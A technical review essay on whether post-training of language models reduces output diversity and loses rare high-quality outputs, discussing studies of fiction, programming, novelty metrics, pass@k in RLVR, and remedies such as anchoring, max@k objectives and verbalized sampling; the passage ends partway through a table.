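Two studies from 2026 measured properties of fiction that a computer can calculate, so they could cover far more text than human judges could read.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave a language model the text of published short stories up to a certain sentence and had it write the next sentence in the same number of tokens as the author's. The model then scored how surprising each version was, using the logarithm of perplexity. Sui repeated this with 28 models, using stories from *The New Yorker* and from a set of writing workshops.

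The human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the model's own. The gap was wider for instruction-tuned and reasoning models than for their base models, and wider for *The New Yorker* than for the workshop stories.

Part of this gap comes from the method. A model draws its own sentence from the same probabilities that it then uses to score it, so a writer who was equally varied but had different habits would still look more surprising. Sui addresses this with a second measure,

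log P(sentence | story so far) − log P(sentence alone),

which gives the extent to which the story makes the sentence more likely. Human sentences scored lower on this as well, so they depended less predictably on what came before. The subtraction may not remove the whole advantage, because the model wrote its sentence in response to that very story, but Sui also reports a supporting check in which a separate model did the scoring. The software also returned reliable probabilities only for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. For any human word outside those 20, Sui had to use a rough estimate, and these are the most surprising words of all.

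Sui also found that texts with higher uncertainty tended to have higher quality scores, with diminishing returns at the extremes. This bears more directly on whether alignment training removes good writing than a measure of variety alone does. But even if surprising writing is better on average, a base model's most surprising stories may not be good, because a base model also surprises readers when its stories become incoherent.

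A story in *The New Yorker* has been revised by its writer and selected by an editor, while the model's sentence is a single random draw. Selection could therefore explain some of the difference between them. The same imbalance weakened the case against ChatGPT's poems.

### The base model varies more than people do

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter OLMo at four stages of training: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning with DPO, and after RLVR. At each stage, the model continued 3,353 human-written stories from four different points, five times from each. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from writing workshops and a website where anyone can publish.

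They measured whether a continuation moved between topics in even or uneven steps, what emotion each sentence expressed, and how much the style varied between stories. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
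| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variance in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The fifth row matters most for whether post-training lost good outputs. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did. Much of the variety that post-training removed was therefore also missing from the work of *The New Yorker*'s writers. Li and colleagues say the base model wrote in too many directions at once. Post-training then overcorrected, leaving about half the human variance and moving the style further from the human one.

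Li and colleagues consider whether post-training edits as a good editor would, removing excess emotion and smoothing out erratic passages. They reject this partly because, they say, the final model was further from human levels of emotion than the base model. Their own percentages do not support that claim. Conflict was 27 points too common in the base model and 12.5 points too rare after RLVR. The error for surprise and curiosity fell from 12 points to 8, and the error for neutral sentences was about the same in both models.

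Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in other model families. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41% of the human sentences. Tuning lowered the models' share from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen2.5-32B, and from well above the human figure to 6 and 8 percentage points below it in a Llama and a Gemma model. On emotion, then, the editing explanation is stronger than they allow. Their better argument against it is that the tuned model moved away from the style of *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited writing in the study.

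The tuned model also varied its style less with the kind of story it was continuing. On the measure in the last row of the table, the human texts from *The New Yorker* differed from those of the other two sources by up to 0.61. After RLVR, the model's continuations of the three sources differed by at most 0.01. Even when given most of a literary story, the model continued in much the same style as it did for amateur fiction. A user who wants something more literary may therefore need to do more than supply a literary opening.

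### Why less variety does not prove a lost upper tail

Neither study shows that post-training removed the best stories. Li and colleagues say they make no claim about story quality, because no readers judged the continuations. Variety can fall whether average quality rises or falls. Suppose a base model's drafts score evenly from 1 to 10. Removing every draft below 6 narrows the range as much as removing every draft above 5, but only the second cut loses good drafts.

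A change in the average is no better as evidence. Someone would have to judge the best drafts from equally large pools.

Someone choosing among drafts of a single story also needs a different figure from the one in the table, which compares different stories. Li and colleagues measured this as well, using the five continuations that each model wrote from the same point. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the variance in style among them to 83% of the base model's, and preference tuning to about 40%, where it stayed after RLVR. This drop is much smaller than the one between stories, and most of it came at the preference-tuning stage. (The move from the base model to the first tuned version also changed the prompt format, so even the 83% is not purely an effect of training.)

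If the tuned model's variance in style is 40% of the base model's, its standard deviation is about 63% of the base model's. This illustration assumes that quality narrowed by the same proportion and is normally distributed. If post-training raised average quality by half of the base model's standard deviation, the base model's best draft would be expected to beat the tuned model's once each had written about eight drafts. If it raised the average by a full standard deviation, each would have to write nearly 200.

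The gain could be much larger than that. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, a model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. If we take that result at face value and assume the same narrowing, the gain would be over two standard deviations, and the base model would need hundreds of millions of drafts to catch up. However, a normal curve is unreliable for drafts that rare, and a model's taste in stories may differ from a reader's. Whether eight drafts would be enough, or no realistic number would be, depends mainly on how much the average story improved, and neither of the 2026 fiction studies measured that with human readers.

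## Studies in which tuned models give more good outputs, not fewer

Neither fiction study separated good variety from bad. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking that text meets a basic quality standard before measuring how much its meaning varies, much as Wen and colleagues filtered out invalid reasoning in mathematics.

When researchers measure variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold, tuned models often show more variety than base models. This is the best evidence that post-training mostly discards outputs of no value.

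### Variety among outputs that work

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call variety among acceptable outputs "effective semantic diversity". It is "semantic" because they compare what the outputs mean or do, so two programs with different variable names but the same behaviour count as one.

The researchers needed tasks that had many acceptable answers and could be checked automatically, so they took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the description of what to compute. Each prompt described only the input and gave an example of it, and the model had to write a function that used it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs were different if their results differed on any of those inputs. For 100 story prompts,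 a language model judged the quality of the stories and how much they differed.

The comparison covered Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tuned versions came from Meta and from the Tulu project, which publishes models from successive stages of post-training. The table shows how effective semantic diversity changed, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. (The standard deviation here is between models and prompt styles, not between individual outputs.)

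| Change | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to any tuned model | +1.34 | +1.50 |
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | +1.36 | +1.66 |
| Base model to DPO | +1.10 | +0.89 |
| Base model to reinforcement learning | +1.54 | +3.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning to DPO | +0.39 | +0.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning | +2.49 | +2.76 |

Every change is positive, and only the +0.39 could easily be due to chance. A standard measure of variety that doesn't account for whether a program runs reversed the ranking, placing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model above Meta's tuned models even though few of the base model's programs were valid.

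In the study by Shypula and colleagues, the preference-tuned models did better overall because many more of their programs worked, not because the models were more inventive. Among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than the models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Their programs were also more alike in structure and wording, so some of the lost variety was only in how the models wrote the code.

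The result for stories is less certain than it appears in the table. In the raw scores for natural-language tasks in the paper's appendix, the Tulu models beat their base models in 30 of 33 pairings, but Meta's own tuned models scored lower than their base models in 10 of 12. These scores are hard to reconcile with the very large average gain from reinforcement learning. If they are accurate, whether tuning increases usable variety depends heavily on who did the tuning.

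### Two outputs or many

An invented example shows how a model can repeat itself more and still score higher. Suppose 30% of a base model's outputs are valid, and two valid outputs differ 90% of the time. For a tuned model, the figures are 90% and 40%. The chance that two random outputs are both valid and different from each other is

base model: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081

tuned model: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324.

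The tuned model scores four times as high, although its valid outputs are much more similar to one another. A user who asks for two ideas is better off with the tuned model.

The pairwise formula that Shypula and colleagues give for programs also counts a valid program and a broken one as different. With the same invented figures, it gives 0.501 for the base model and 0.504 for the tuned one, so the advantage disappears. They say they use it when comparing only valid programs, where this problem cannot arise, and that most of their other results are counts of the distinct valid programs among the 32.

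Counting distinct outputs can give a different answer from comparing pairs. Suppose two valid outputs from the base model differ 90% of the time, as they would if its valid outputs were spread evenly over ten kinds. The tuned model might produce only two kinds of valid output, split 72% to 28%, and two of its valid outputs would still differ 40% of the time. The table gives the expected number of different valid kinds as the number of outputs grows.

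| Outputs drawn | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The base model moves ahead at the seventh output, the same kind of crossover as in the pass@k curves. The pairwise score does not show this crossover.

The real programming results are therefore stronger evidence than a pairwise score alone, because they come from 32 outputs per prompt and the tuned models were still ahead. They might not stay ahead at 1,000 outputs per prompt. Shypula and colleagues call for tests with more samples, in case some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

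### Scoring originality and quality together

A program that runs may still be one that thousands of people have written before. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a paper that has also appeared as *Measuring LLM Novelty as the Frontier of Original and High-Quality Output*, wanted a measure that an output could not satisfy by being merely strange or merely competent. They scored each output for originality and quality and took the harmonic mean,

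novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

Originality is the share of an output's four-, five- or six-word sequences that do not occur in the model's training data. The method therefore works only for models whose training data is public, in this case the OLMo and Pythia families. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated quality from 1 to 5, and Padmakumar and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a 0–1 scale. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62.

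Each model completed simple children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry as instructed, and solved practical problems with a limited set of household objects. Each task had 250 prompts, and each model produced one output per prompt. The base models' prompts included five worked examples, which makes the comparison fairer to them.

The study's only comparison relevant to post-training is between the 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model and a version trained with demonstrations and DPO. The table uses five-word sequences, and the reference answers come from the datasets.

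| Task and source | Quality | Average novelty | Novelty of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reference answers | 0.876 | 0.503 | 0.639 |
| Stories, base model | 0.766 | 0.477 | 0.728 |
| Stories, tuned model | 0.852 | 0.547 | 0.735 |
| Poetry, reference answers | 0.626 | 0.363 | 0.888 |
| Poetry, base model | 0.394 | 0.258 | 0.810 |
| Poetry, tuned model | 0.617 | 0.594 | 0.917 |
| Household problems, reference answers | 0.908 | 0.728 | 0.841 |
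| Household problems, base model | 0.458 | 0.434 | 0.695 |
| Household problems, tuned model | 0.620 | 0.560 | 0.738 |

The tuned model has higher average novelty on all three tasks, both because its outputs are better and because their wording is less likely to appear in the training data. On poetry, the share of five-word sequences not found in the training data rose from 41% to 71%. Padmakumar and colleagues note that an earlier measure, the Creativity Index, had shown originality falling after RLHF. They suggest the results may differ because the earlier work checked wording against a large collection of internet text, while they checked it against each model's own training data.

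The study includes no tuned versions of the Pythia models, so their results show only the effect of size. On average, their answers were less novel than the reference answers on nearly every measure. On household problems, the top tenth of the larger Pythia model's answers was more novel than the smaller model's only at some sequence lengths, although the paper describes the improvement with size as uniform.

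Raising the sampling temperature did not close the gap between the OLMo models. It made the base model's wording more original but lowered the quality of its output, so novelty rose at first and then declined.

Padmakumar and colleagues compared the best tenth of each model's outputs as well as the average. The top-tenth results, in the last column of the table, are the most relevant to whether tuning removes rare good outputs. The tuned model did better on all three tasks at all three sequence lengths. If post-training had removed the best outputs, the base model should have done better in at least some of these comparisons. However, the margin on stories was tiny, and each top tenth contains only 25 outputs.

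The same data also show that an average can misrepresent the best outputs. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly told the tuned model to avoid ideas it had already used. On poetry, measured with six-word sequences, average novelty rose by 0.008 while the novelty of the top tenth fell by 0.040. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but they illustrate why the top tenth should be compared separately.

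### Most unusual wording is not creative

Counting unseen word sequences is an easy way to measure originality, but readers may not find unfamiliar wording creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction closely and rated individual expressions. Half the passages in the main study came from *The New Yorker* and half from two OLMo models. An expression counted as creative only if a writer thought it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original.

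The writers gave 8,618 ratings. When they rated expressions in the top quarter for unusual wording, they did not call the expression creative about 91% of the time. For 79% of the distinct expressions in that quarter, none of the writers who rated the expression called it creative.

In one of the unusual expressions, GPT-5's narrator said prayers "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs." The wording is new, but a writer thought it did not fit the passage. A writer found "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative, although its wording is quite ordinary by this measure.

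The writers called 9% of the expressions in the most unusual quarter creative and the other 91% not creative, but 9% is higher than the average rate. They marked only about 7% of all expressions as original, and a creative expression also had to make sense. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that each one-standard-deviation increase in unusual wording nearly doubles the odds that a writer will call an expression creative.

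Writers often do not value unseen word sequences, which weakens arguments on both sides. If tuning makes a model's wording more conventional, most of the unusual expressions it removes were probably not creative, but some probably were. The case for the tuned OLMo model is also weaker, because its higher originality scores on poetry come from unseen word sequences. GPT-4o's quality ratings reduce this problem, but they may not match a professional writer's judgment.

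The study also gives some reason to distrust unusual wording from models in particular. More unusual expressions fitted their context as well as ordinary ones in the human passages, but less well in the OLMo passages, especially those from the newer and larger model. A base model's strangest lines may therefore contain a smaller share of good ones than a human writer's. The study did not compare base models with tuned ones, so it cannot show whether tuning improves that share.

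### One long answer in place of several short ones

In an earlier paper, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued that tuning removes little of value from models' answers to questions. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Meta's chat version on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was.

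The chat model's answers were much more alike than the base model's but also much longer, about 11 times as long on the disputed questions. Each one tended to contain points spread over several base-model answers. The base model usually answered these questions with yes or no, and different samples could take different sides, while the chat model usually presented both sides in every answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which the range of views appears across many answers, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range.

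Lake and colleagues then looked for useful information that the chat model had lost. For each question, they drew five answers from the base model and asked GPT-4 how helpful each one was and how much of its information the chat model's answer already contained. Base-model answers with a lot of information missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to repeat what it had already covered. They concluded that most of the apparent loss of variety came from quality control and from combining information into longer answers.

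They also showed that a base model could produce answers very similar to the chat model's if the prompt contained examples and a summary of the desired answer. This is evidence that the base model was already capable of giving the chat model's answers. They did not test whether a suitable prompt could make the chat model produce the base model's best answers.

The argument works well for information, but not for poems, proofs or programs. Someone who wants advice on managing time loses little if one answer contains the suggestions of five, though they have more to read. But five good poems cannot be combined into one that keeps what was good in each, and a proof that only mentions an elegant method does not use it. Opinions can suffer too, because a balanced summary of two positions is often less persuasive than the best case for either.

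More recent results are less uniform. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, quality control explained most of the lost variety in short programs but not in mathematics. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided fine-tuning narrowed the range of views a model would express, so post-training does not automatically gather views into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes such breadth a goal of training.

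### Adequate outputs and excellent ones

These studies are strong evidence that tuned models give more usable outputs. They don't show that tuned models keep the best outputs, because they count every output that passes a quality bar equally, whether it is brilliant or dull.

Rare excellent outputs have little effect on such a score. In the earlier invented example, suppose one in every 1,000 of the base model's outputs is brilliant, and training turns all of these into invalid ones. The share of valid outputs falls from 30% to 29.9%, and effective diversity falls from 0.0810 to 0.0805. Even a tiny gain in the number of ordinary valid outputs would hide the loss of every brilliant one.

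The programming data have this limitation because the automatic check tests whether a program is valid, not how good it is. One prompt supplies four numbers that look like the latitudes and longitudes of two places. A program that calculates the distance between the places is valid, but so is one that adds the four numbers. There are 3,456 programs per model and prompt style, so each set should contain three or four one-in-1,000 outputs, but the check does not identify them. The prompts also set no goal, so there is no agreed standard for the best program. The story prompts would be more useful, because readers could rank the stories, but Shypula and colleagues compared usable variety, not the best story from each model.

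Lake and colleagues' analysis of the question-answering data reports the general tendency, which a few exceptional answers would hardly affect. The same data could be used to test more directly whether tuning removed excellent answers. They drew 2,420 answers from the base model, and their ratings show which, if any, were both very helpful and largely absent from the chat model's answer. If tuning removed excellent answers, some should be in that group, and someone could read them and judge whether they were better than the chat model's. The test would still favour the chat model, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely answers even rarer.

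Padmakumar and colleagues did look at the top of the distribution, and their results count against the claim that tuning removes good outputs. But they looked at the top tenth, while the claim is usually about much rarer outputs, such as the best one in 1,000. With one output for each of 250 prompts, there is a 78% chance that a model's sample would include no one-in-1,000 output. The top tenth also mixes answers to different prompts, so it partly reflects which prompts were easy, whereas someone choosing among drafts wants the best answer to a single prompt.

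The scoring scale also makes rare excellent outputs hard to detect. GPT-4o gave points for qualities such as following the instruction, coherence and correct grammar, so a competent line of poetry can earn full marks. When Padmakumar and colleagues used six-word sequences, the top tenth of the reference poetry averaged 0.988 out of 1, so better poetry could hardly score higher. Direct comparisons like those in the poetry contest avoid this ceiling, but that contest had too few poems to reveal rare excellent ones.

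The professional writers recruited by Saakyan and colleagues could make finer judgments than GPT-4o's rating scale allows. The study's method would suit a comparison of base and tuned models if each model wrote many drafts from the same prompt and the writers did not know which model had written each draft. In that study, a writer spent two to three hours on ten passages of about 400 words. At that pace, one writer would need 400 to 600 hours to read 1,000 drafts from each of two models for a single prompt.

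## Why training can lose good outputs, and training changed to keep them

Nothing in the goal of RLVR requires a model to lose correct answers. Under the formula for ideal training, an output's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(β · r), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of training. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model solves a problem with probability p. After ideal training, it solves the problem with probability

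p e^β / (p e^β + 1 − p).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), have grown by a factor of e^β, so their logarithm has grown by the same amount, β, for every problem. If β is 3, a success rate of 0.3 becomes about 0.90, and a rate of 0.01 becomes about 0.17.

Zhou points out that this ideal can't explain the crossovers, because it raises every success rate that starts above zero, so the tuned model would lead at every k. The ideal also preserves the mix of correct answers to each problem. If an elegant proof made up one in 300 of the correct answers before training, it would still make up one in 300 afterwards, and there would be more correct answers in total.

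### What a group of eight attempts misses

Real training works from samples, and GRPO learns nothing about a problem from a group of attempts that all fail. With groups of eight, a solution with a probability of 0.01 per attempt appears in only 7.7% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.002 appears in 1.6%.

This explains why a rare solution may not become more common, but not why it would become rarer. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO doesn't reinforce the wrong answers either. When one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO strongly reinforces it, with an advantage of about +2.6 compared with −0.4 for each failure.

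Sampling favours correct solutions that are already common. If one method appears 30 times as often as another, training reinforces it about 30 times as often, and the gap between the two tends to widen. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) measures this as growth in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which would ideally stay constant. The model can keep solving a problem while the more unusual solution becomes less likely, and pass@k would not show the loss.

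Kim and colleagues' remedy changes how some of the updates are calculated. It shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that hurts performance most, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original parameters. This steers training towards solutions that still perform well when the parameters change slightly. They report higher pass@256 with three training algorithms and no loss of single-attempt accuracy. Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results because it assumes that the correction outweighs the approximation errors over the whole run.

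### Updates from other problems

Most of the lost problems in the pass@k studies were test problems, which the models never attempted during training. Solutions to these problems can only have become rarer because of updates on other problems. All updates change the same parameters, so a habit that earns reward on most training problems can spread to problems where it fails.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* represents this with a simple model in which a language model uses several strategies, in the same proportions for every problem. Training multiplies each strategy's share by e^(τf), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Here f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, and τ is the amount of training.

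For example, suppose algebra always solves 60 of 100 problems, geometry always solves five others, and nothing solves the remaining 35. The base model uses algebra in 90% of its attempts and geometry in 10%. The results below are for τ = 5.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts using geometry | 10% | 0.7% |
| pass@1 | 54.5% | 59.6% |
| pass@64 | 65.0% | 61.8% |

Geometry's share fell because algebra worked more often on other problems, not because training penalised geometry for failing on its own five. The same paper proves that no problem's success rate would fall if the model could learn about each problem separately and training used exact averages instead of samples.

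Zhou combines the two causes. Rare solutions seldom appear in the samples, so nothing raises their probability again when updates from easier problems lower it. This is plausible, and it may help explain why Yang found that training locked a minority of problems onto a wrong answer while making equally hard ones easier. The outcome would depend on which habits training rewarded on other problems. But Zhou did not track individual solutions through training to check this.

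### Anchoring the model on problems it rarely solves

Zhou tested the explanation by changing the training. Before training on a problem, the software draws eight attempts from the base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, the software replaces the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model's token probabilities on that problem. This rule protected about 70% of the training problems.

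The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and Omni-MATH problems, with 256 attempts per test problem. The GRPO and anchoring results are averages of three training runs, and the results for the other trained models each come from a single run.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0 | 73.0 |
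| GRPO, stopped after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0 | 70.2 |
| GRPO with the same penalty on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unpredictable tokens | 22.9 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, protecting a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| GRPO, leaving out the protected problems | 26.7 | 70.5 |

Anchoring improved both measures in all three runs. Simply leaving out the protected problems gave a little under half of the improvement, so the anchor itself seems to help. Early stopping showed that the last 700 steps of ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 by almost two points without improving single-attempt accuracy.

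Some of Zhou's numbers need checking, though. In a further test on 3,000 problems, Zhou counts about 654 lost problems without anchoring and 91 with it among those the base model rarely solved. Another table lists only about 201 lost problems of all kinds, so the two totals cannot describe the same set. The average GRPO scores of 25.1 and 68.3 also exactly match those Yue and colleagues published for step 150 of their own run, although Zhou trained for 1,000 steps and describes the results as direct measurements. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

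Anchoring can prevent the loss of a solution but can't restore one that has stopped appearing, because the penalty uses only text that the current model writes.

### Rewarding only the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward per attempt. People who sample many attempts care about the best one, so several groups have trained models to maximise pass@k directly, or max@k, its counterpart for graded rewards.

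*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through "expected improvement", in which an attempt earns credit for the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others, and nothing if it doesn't. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct attempt earns credit only if the others all fail, so its average credit is (1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. For k = 8, this is 0.93 at a success rate of 0.01, 0.08 at 0.3, and practically zero at 0.9. Training therefore gives almost no weight to problems that the model already solves reliably and concentrates on rare successes.

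The graded version is closer to what a reader of stories would want. If the best of seven other drafts scored 7, a draft scoring 9 earns a credit of 2, and a draft scoring 6 earns nothing. Raising the typical draft from 5 to 6 is worth little under this objective unless it also improves the best of the eight. But if the scoring model rates an excellent story no higher than a competent one, the excellent story earns no extra credit, and training may not preserve it.

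*Pass@K Policy Optimization*, an earlier paper, used this credit directly. The credit is never negative, which makes the updates noisy. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline calculated from the other attempts, so the credits in each group sum to zero. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the variance of the updates by 77.4% on average. Across five mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was 2.4% higher than with the earlier method on that model and 5.2% higher on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

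Those gains are over another training method, not the starting models, so they don't measure how many of the starting models' rare solutions survived. Even with the changed objective, if every attempt in a group fails, they all still earn the same credit and the model learns nothing from them.

### Training for longer, or with help from a teacher

With ProRL, NVIDIA tried to get past the limits of the base model by continuing reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. NVIDIA reports that the successor, ProRL v2, kept improving on both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model on a few kinds of puzzle, but in question-by-question counts, both Wu and colleagues and Yang found that it had stopped solving at least three times as many problems as it had started solving.

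The puzzle results show that long training can add abilities, but not that it protects old ones. In other runs, the losses grew as training continued. NVIDIA later presented BroRL, which makes more attempts at each problem, as a way past the point where further training steps stop helping. It reports that the share of groups passing a filter for useful comparisons rose from 41% to 62%. This fits the sampling explanation, because a solution with a probability of 0.01 appears in under 8% of groups of eight attempts, 47% of groups of 64 and more than 99% of groups of 512. The extra attempts take computing time, and in the runs by Yue and colleagues, going from 8 to 32 attempts helped only slightly.

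More attempts can't help with a problem that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a stronger model as a teacher for a few of these. They repeat three steps, three times over:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, with three different random seeds. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
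2. The teacher model writes worked solutions to just 20 problems. Ten are problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten are problems that it fails to solve in 256. The model then trains on these solutions.
3. Ordinary GRPO follows, on a range of difficulty chosen so that enough problems produce some correct attempts.

Cai and colleagues tried this on five models, at least three of which were already tuned, and compared it with ordinary RLVR. The table gives the average pass@256 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

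| Starting model | Before | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But ordinary RLVR raised one model's score by 14 points and lowered another's by 15, so the same recipe can help or harm depending on the starting model. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR also beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

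After training with the curriculum, the models still failed on some problems they had solved before. Before training, the five models together failed on 538 problems within 256 attempts. Afterwards they solved 226 of those but failed on 350 problems in total, 38 of which they had previously solved. The totals are uncertain because the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, while the count of individual problems gives 86.

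Some of the improvement may also come from finishing more responses. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary Qwen assistant. A tight limit on response length would produce that pattern, and Yang's tests showed that such limits can strongly distort pass@k. The gains on AIME could also include lucky guesses.

The curriculum differs from ordinary RLVR in the teacher's solutions and in the choice of problems, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The teacher's solutions are a likely cause, because every time Yue et al., Wu et al. and Yang et al. compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on solutions from outside the model, the fine-tuned model did better at large k.

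### When raters prefer the familiar

Preference tuning can lose good outputs even when optimisation is perfect, because the reward may undervalue them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this happens through typicality bias, human raters' tendency to favour familiar text. They draw on findings in cognitive psychology and report evidence of the bias in existing preference datasets. Their claim is stronger than the one the poetry contest supported, since raters' preferences there were roughly unrelated to originality.

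The effect is easy to add to the formula for the ideal. Suppose that the reward for an output is its true quality q plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. A positive α means that raters give extra credit to text that the base model finds likely. The ideal solution is then

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · q(y)).

The exponent above 1 makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer, even when they are equally good. Suppose one poem is 1,000 times less likely than another under the base model. For that ratio to stay the same after training, the rarer poem must be better by α times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9α. If α is 0.2 and quality is scored from 1 to 10, that is about 1.4 points. If the rarer poem is only one point better and β is 5, it becomes almost seven times rarer relative to the common one, and training harder makes it rarer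 still.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because they would contain the same bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would favour conventional responses. How much training loses in practice depends on the size of α for very good and very unusual writing, and a bias measured on everyday answers may not apply to such writing.

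One response is to give unusual training examples more weight. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) did this for fiction in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*. They calculated how much each training story differed in meaning or style from others written for the same prompt. They then used this difference as a weight in DPO and a related method, so the model learned more from a preferred story if it was unlike the rest.

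They report that the trained model's stories varied in meaning about as much as a set of human-written ones, and more than stories from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. A scoring model rated their quality about as high as that of stories from the best of those three. This is good evidence that preference tuning doesn't have to make stories alike. It is weaker evidence about the best stories, because an automatic score for typical quality may miss what makes a story exceptional. The weighting also can't help an unusual story that raters have already rejected, since it only strengthens what the model learns from stories they preferred. A survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), lists several related methods, including one that keeps rare but high-quality responses when developers select training data and one that directly rewards novelty and surprise.

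In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) instead taught a tuned model to insert a special marker that opens a more creative passage, written more like a base model's text, while keeping the quality of a tuned model elsewhere. People rated the resulting stories as more creative than those of ordinary tuned models in 70.3% of cases. The extra variety also helped with mathematics. After GRPO, the model scored about 5 percentage points higher on the MATH benchmark than one given the same training from the usual starting point. The sampling explanation predicts this gain, since a model that tries more approaches will find more rare successes to learn from.

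### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user prompts the model to write several answers and state a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user, or a program, then picks one of the five jokes at random, weighted by those probabilities.

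A model that has learned to give the most typical answer will keep telling the same joke when someone asks for one. When someone asks for five, a typical answer is a list of different jokes. If the model also states a probability for each joke, it writes that number as text, so the number may not match how often the model would tell the joke.

In verbalized sampling, asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, on simple questions with many acceptable answers. It measured coverage, or how much of the range of acceptable answers appeared.

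| Prompt | Llama 8B, 100 answers | GPT-4o, 100 answers | Llama 8B, 1,000 answers | GPT-4o, 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for many answers | 92.4% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 94.1% |
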